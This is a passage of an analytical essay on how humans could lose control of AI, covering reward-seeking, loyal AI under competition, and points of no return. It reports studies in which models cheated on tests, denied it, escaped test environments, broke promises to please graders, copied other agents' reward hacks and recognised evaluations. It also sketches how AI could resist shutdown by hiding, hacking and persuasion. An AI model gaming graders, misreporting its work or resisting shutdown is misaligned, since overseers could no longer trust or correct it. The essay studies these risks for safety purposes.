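| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
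| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates are encouraging because they come from some of the most capable models available. Cheating evidently does not have to increase with ability, and developers can probably do a lot to reduce it. But a model could score well because it recognises tests rather than because it does what people want. The UK's AI Security Institute also had worse results. It found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Models have also entered outside systems during tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

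### Pleasing the grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, have investigated why models behave well. In training, an automated *grader* scores a model's work. A model trying to do what its developers intend (Cotra's saint) and one trying only to get a good score (Cotra's sycophant) will act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so good behaviour in those cases can't show which kind of model it is.

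In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which finishing the work meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

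The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

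Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users against developers and left the grader out. This suggests that training made the models more attentive to the grader in particular. However, the versions came from a run without safety training, so the results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised the set-up as a test and picked the answer they expected to look best.

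A model that obeys to get a good score gives people much less security than one that aims to do what they want. Such a model may value the score for itself, or it may pursue the score to protect a different goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model of the second kind has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect it. Its obedience would end when people lost the means to enforce it, much as step 4 predicts for inertia. Developers would also struggle to train this tendency away, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same reward as a loyal one.

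Obedience may also depend on what other AI systems do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

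Hume's subjects obeyed partly because they expected everyone else to. Vaid's agents behave somewhat like them, so a company could find each of its models obedient when tested alone, yet see them stop obeying once they worked together. But cheating on a task is far less serious than defying an owner, and no one has shown that defiance would spread in the same way.

Training can therefore already make AI do what people ask most of the time. Nobody yet knows whether AI does so for reasons that would still hold if human oversight ended, and the results from o3's training are a reason to doubt it.

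### Loyal AI in a competitive world

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that even if developers solved this problem and made every AI system loyal to its user, people could still lose their influence, because competition would push companies and governments away from what people want. Both shipping owners in the earlier example could have had perfectly loyal software. It would still have advised each of them to dismiss her checkers before her rival undercut her, because doing so was good for each owner individually.

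Software loyal to its owner also has no particular loyalty to the dockers or anyone else. AI that served humanity as a whole might do better, but in the Future of Life Institute's *How humans could lose power without an AI takeover*, Duvenaud discusses why people may come to dislike the idea of building it. A company would presumably prefer software that always took its side.

The best reply is that loyal AI could also help people see where competition is taking them and agree to stop. The two owners' systems could work out that neither gains from dismissing her checkers, and draft an agreement to keep them. An owner who broke it would save $2 a container. If *q* is the chance of catching her and *F* the fine per container, the agreement deters her when

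*qF* > 2.

With a fine of $10, inspectors would have to catch more than one breach in five. That might be too expensive with human inspectors but easy for AI that could read every company's records. The agreement could also cover twenty companies instead of two, because AI could handle the negotiations between all 190 pairs of companies. But a dishonest owner could use her own loyal AI to falsify her records.

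A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay about gradual disempowerment thought the main uncertainty was whether problems like it get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The commenter imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to a threat. The less capable ones might also refuse any complicated deal, fearing it would eventually leave them powerless.

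Loyal AI would probably help most when everyone would gain from an agreement but cannot afford to negotiate or enforce it, as with the shipping owners. It would help much less when the parties have conflicting goals. Two governments that each want the stronger army will not agree just because they have better advisers. People would also have to want the help. OpenAI now asks its models to support people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, but developers and users can change most of the Spec's rules, which are only defaults, and a company in a hurry may prefer software that doesn't slow it down with warnings.

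### Whose orders count

OpenAI's models have three groups of people to obey. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The public is not one of these groups, but its members can influence the models through laws or as customers.

Obedient AI could therefore leave only a minority of people in control. Bales defines disenfranchisement as a loss of influence by humanity as a species, so humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense even if a single dictator decided everything. He mentions that a group of people might use AI to disempower everyone else, but treats this as a separate danger.

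More reliable obedience would increase this danger. The sultans of Egypt had to keep the loyalty of their Mamluks, and every ruler since has needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted of perfectly obedient AI would not need anyone's good opinion, and Hume's claim that force is always on the side of the governed would no longer be true.

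OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". But a company that trains a model to respect the boundaries it sets has a great deal of control itself, whatever its intentions.

Developers could train AI to refuse certain orders, such as rigging an election or firing on protesters. This would protect people from a tyrant, as soldiers who refused orders might, but the AI would sometimes overrule humans based on its own judgement of what was wrong. If it judged badly, it might refuse a legitimate government's order to shut down.

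A different safeguard would make AI obey a procedure instead of a person. For example, changing the rules of a military AI might require the consent of a court, a legislature and the company that built it. A would-be dictator would then have to win over people in all three, and so would again depend on other people's opinions, as Hume thought every ruler did. The safeguard would have to cover every system capable enough to matter, because otherwise a dictator could use one that obeyed only its owner.

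## What would make the change irreversible

A rule that subjects military AI to a court and a legislature has to exist before anyone builds a capable system without it, because such a system could help its owner defeat the rule. Step 5 is a similar claim about human control as a whole, that people cannot regain it once they have lost it. This claim needs its own evidence, because showing that people have lost control does not show that the loss is permanent. The loss could also be permanent without a single moment when it became so.

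### Too late before anything has happened

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people planning for an AI takeover should care less about the day it happens than about the day it becomes too late to prevent. He called that day the point of no return, which he defined as the day when people working to reduce the risks of AI "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before AI held any political power.

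He gave three examples. In the first, a laboratory has a superhuman AI isolated from the outside world and nobody knows how to make it safe, while rivals who will not listen are about to build and release their own. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that no politician could slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has made public debate so partisan that no government would take the danger seriously. In the last two examples, AI is still far from matching people at most tasks.

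### The falling ball

Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, accepted the practical advice but objected to the concept of a point of no return. In a comment on *The date of AI Takeover*, he argued that such a point exists only relative to a set of measures someone could take. His example is a 1 kg ball in free fall. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground unless they know what is available to stop it.

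Momentum is mass times speed, and gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so the ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second. If the only way to stop it is a net that can hold *X* kg·m/s, the latest time to catch it is

*X*/9.8 seconds.

A net that holds 19.6 kg·m/s must catch the ball within 2 seconds, and one that holds 29.4 within 3.

Suppose the ball starts 30 metres up, so that it lands after about 2.5 seconds. The point of no return comes half a second before landing with the weaker net, but never with the stronger one, which would still hold just above the ground. If the weaker net takes a second to swing into place, its owner has to decide within the first second, by which time the ball has fallen only about 5 metres. Similarly, a government that needs three years to pass and enforce a law has to start at least three years before the point of no return.

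The measures also have to be ones that people could realistically find and carry out. In principle, as another commenter pointed out, someone could always type the code for a friendly superintelligence, so it would never be too late if that counted.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with Davis. His post had defined the turning point relative to a particular "we" with some influence to lose, and he thought most readers already understood it that way. But Davis expected influence over something so complicated to shrink in many small steps, none of which would provide a useful date. He wrote that people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he was measuring from the influence people have now, so the turning point comes when most of that is gone.

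If influence fades smoothly, this answer gives a later date the later someone asks. Suppose people's influence halves every five years, and the point of no return comes when they have lost nine-tenths of the influence they had when the question was asked. That point is always about 17 years away, so someone asking in 2026 would put it in 2043, and someone asking in 2036 would put it in 2053. The definition gives a stable date only if most of the loss happens quickly, and Davis is right that nobody should take this for granted. Kokotajlo may have come to agree, since in 2022 he published a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* ("PONR" is short for point of no return).

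*The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all agreed that they should. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Either trend could eventually make a ban unenforceable. Nobody knows how far chips would have to spread, or how to measure whether an AI system could carry on dangerous research by itself, so the paper advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. Acting early is sensible when the deadline is unknown and the precaution does little harm, but a ban that comes ten years too soon could mean giving up a great deal.

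### Unable to switch it off, or unwilling

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes two points of no return in *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025). The *hard* point comes when AI systems are powerful enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The *soft* point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, for example because AI has become part of their economy, armed forces or love lives. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and be about as difficult to reverse.

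One reader thought people had clearly passed the soft point already. Another brought up GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users had grown attached to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users objected, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers, though the model itself had done nothing to prevent its removal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests, so the users' attachment had made the model harder to switch off, but not impossible. The episode is also weak evidence about whether people could give up AI altogether, since both times OpenAI was offering users a newer model instead.

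The reader who mentioned GPT-4o would put the point of no return later, when even the people in charge can no longer either discover that an AI system has the wrong aims or do anything about it.

Alfour also describes the soft point as the time when too little "geopolitical will" is left to turn off very powerful AI. A critic replied that political will can return, so its absence cannot be a point of no return. For example, China's leader might decide to stop superintelligence and threaten nuclear war over it, or voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government that opposed it. The critic's main doubt about the voters was that four years is a very long time in AI. Alfour answered that institutions could become so captive that no independent will to govern remained, which he distinguished from a passing lack of interest.

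That is a much stronger condition. *Who Can Say No?* defines *technical control* as people's ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. People have *institutional control* if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. People lose technical control at Alfour's hard point. At the soft point as he explained it to his critic, they lose institutional control, although the off switch may still work. The critic is right about a government that merely lacks interest, because it could change its mind next year. But a government might never be able to change its mind if the companies it ought to restrain also wrote its laws and briefed its ministers.

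### What it would cost to go back

Alfour's two points correspond to two possible reasons the change could be irreversible. AI could resist returning control, or people could stop wanting it back. Dependence on AI and the loss of human skills could also keep people from regaining control. Each of these four causes would make reversal difficult in a different way, and most do not require AI to be as capable as people.

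If AI systems resisted, people would have to defeat them to regain control. They would need to find every copy of the system and cut off its power or destroy the computers it ran on, losing everything else those computers did. To defeat people, the AI would need to be at least as good as they are at the skills that decide such a conflict, such as hiding, breaking into other computers and persuading people to protect it, but not at unrelated skills such as plumbing. As long as the AI relied on people to repair its machines, they could also win by refusing to work and waiting for the machines to break down. People would not have that option against a self-sufficient AI, and resistance by such a system is the most likely way for a loss of control to become irreversible.

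Dependence on AI can make the change hard to reverse even if nobody resists. If AI ran the hospitals, the power grid and the food deliveries, switching it off overnight would kill people. AI wouldn't have to be as capable as people for this to happen, since cities already depend on electricity in the same way. A slow withdrawal is much easier than a sudden one. Nuclear power supplied about 30 percent of Germany's electricity in 2000, when the government and the power companies agreed to phase it out, and the last three reactors closed in 2023. Germany could do this because it had other sources of power. People who wanted to do without AI would also need substitutes, either simpler software or trained staff, and they would have to keep enough control to carry out the plan for decades. The first country to try it would be at a disadvantage against countries that kept using AI.

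Lost skills are fairly easy to recover while somebody still has them. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, because satellites did the job better. It brought the subject back in 2015, when the navy had begun worrying about attacks on its satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so it could help.

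A skill is much harder to recover once nobody has it. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material for its nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had left, so learning to make Fogbank again took years and tens of millions of dollars. This skill was lost without AI as capable as people, but such AI would make recovery harder, because few people would spend years learning a job that AI does better.

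A lost desire to return is different, because people can simply change their minds. AI doesn't have to be as capable as people for this to happen either, as GPT-4o's users demonstrated. And people who could take back control but would rather not have arguably lost nothing. The danger is that their skills fade and their dependence grows while they are content. Suppose it would cost $10 million today to put a country's ports back under human management, and the cost rises by 20 percent a year. If a scandal then makes voters willing to spend $50 million, that is enough only if it happens within about 8.8 years. If the scandal were bad enough for them to spend $200 million, they would have about 16 years. The amount voters are willing to pay plays the same role as the strength of Davis's net. If AI systems also chose most of what people read, voters might never hear of the scandal.

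### A threshold in a model

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* presents a model of how institutions lose their skills, from which it derives its "reversibility threshold". Let *C* be the capacity of human institutions to contest and change what AI recommends, and *D* the share of decisions that they leave to AI without deliberating. Capacity the following year is

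*C* × (1 − *δD* − *α*),

where *δ* is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and *α* is a further loss that applies only when the institutions leave their capacity unused. Institutions with less capacity delegate more, which erodes their capacity faster. The threshold is the level of capacity below which they would no longer rebuild it.

The paper sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, drawing on studies of outsourcing and of skills that people stop practising. Institutions that delegated everything and never used their own judgement would lose 17 percent of their capacity a year, and half of it in less than four years. In simulations with these values, institutions cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Lower values lengthen this to 40 to 50 years, and higher values shorten it to 8 to 12. Formal channels for contesting AI's recommendations delay the crossing to about 25 years in the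 central case but do not prevent it.

These results come from a model, and nobody has measured such a threshold in a real government. The equation has no term for recovery, so *C* can fall or stay level but never rise. Steady delegation will therefore eventually push it below any threshold. The paper treats the appearance of a threshold in all three scenarios as a sign that the finding is robust, but the form of the equation guarantees that one will appear.

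A small change to the equation gives a different result. Suppose institutions also train enough people each year to restore 8.5 percent of their original capacity. Even if they delegate everything, capacity now levels off at

0.085 ÷ 0.17 = 0.5,

or half of what it was. Whether the loss is irreversible then depends on whether they keep paying for the training. The paper's own remedies are partly ways to make sure that they do. It proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work, and a set of important decisions on which people must deliberate even though AI would be faster. It reports that capacity recovers if governments adopt all its reforms, which the equation as written does not allow.

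The paper also cites as historical evidence US federal spending on prevention, which by its count fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never regained its old level after the financial crisis. It describes this as a fall from about 86 percent of all federal spending to about 52 percent. Those percentages cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even correct figures would show only what politicians chose to fund, not that they had become unable to choose differently.

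### A long loss and a permanent one

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI alone does not meet this test, nor does temporary delegation. For example, a government that lets AI run its tax system for ten years has only delegated the work if it can still change the system's goals or replace it.

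According to the same analysis, a failure to recover by some date does not show that a loss is permanent. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and the Poles did not have a fully independent state again until 1918. An observer in 1900, after 105 years without recovery, could easily have called the loss permanent. Similarly, a forecast that people will not regain control from AI by 2100 does not show that they never will. To call the loss irreversible, someone has to explain why people would still be unable to regain control after that date.

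Poland is also a counterexample to step 5 as it stands, because the Poles regained independence without becoming stronger than the three empires that ruled them. The empires fought one another in the First World War, and all three collapsed. AI systems might come into conflict with one another too. But the Poles could take advantage of the collapse because they had kept their language and many had experience of government, especially in the part Austria ruled. If AI systems came into conflict after people had forgotten how to run a power grid, people might gain nothing from it.

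### When the time left is too short

Gardels's *Noema* article *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports a podcast interview in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two transitions. At the *loss-of-control transition*, AI becomes capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not they match what people want, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". An earlier transition, much harder to notice, comes when the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time people need to work out how to control AI. Russell said that most people he talks to think the earlier transition has already happened.

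Gardels takes Russell to mean that AI has now also crossed the loss-of-control threshold. But in the quoted remarks, Russell describes only the earlier transition as past, and he presents that as other people's opinion.

The earlier transition need not be final. Suppose people will lose control of AI in five years but need eight to solve the control problem. If they stopped making AI more capable for four years and continued the safety research, they would have nine years to do eight years' work. The transition is therefore a point of no return only for people who cannot slow AI down, as Davis's argument implies.

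Russell doubts that companies can slow down by themselves, because investors would fire a chief executive who stopped alone. He said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want to stop, but only if everyone else does. The head of one AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered such a disaster the best case, because without it a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe might come later.

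### Which could come first

Parity here means that AI matches people at running companies and ministries. Parity, the loss of effective control and the point of no return could happen at different times, and any of them could come first.

If AI obeyed people or still needed their work, it could become as capable as they are long before they lost effective control or the change became irreversible. The shipping owner's software might plan better than anyone she could hire for twenty years before she lost the power to overrule it. She might still be able to replace it for another ten years, until the last people who knew how to run a fleet had retired. Parity also comes first in Kokotajlo's laboratory example, but there it becomes too late to prevent a takeover before people lose effective control, while they still control everything outside the laboratory.

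People could also lose effective control before AI is as capable as they are. Officials might come to rely on a mediocre system that they could not check or overrule in time, even though it did the job worse than their predecessors had. They could still return to the old methods, as the navy did, while somebody remembered them. If they waited too long, the loss of control could become irreversible before AI matched human abilities.

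In Kokotajlo's example of AI that is good only at persuasion, the point of no return comes before both parity and the loss of effective control, which could then follow in either order. People are still better than AI at nearly everything and could switch off every machine, but they will never agree to do it.

Parity, the loss of human control and the point at which that loss became irreversible would coincide only under two conditions. Human control would have to depend entirely on people being more capable than AI, with no help from inertia, dependence or obedience, so that it ended as soon as that advantage did. AI would also have to be able to defeat every attempt to restore human control from that day on. Without those conditions, parity is a poor warning sign. A government that waited for it before acting might still have decades left, or might have missed its last chance years earlier.
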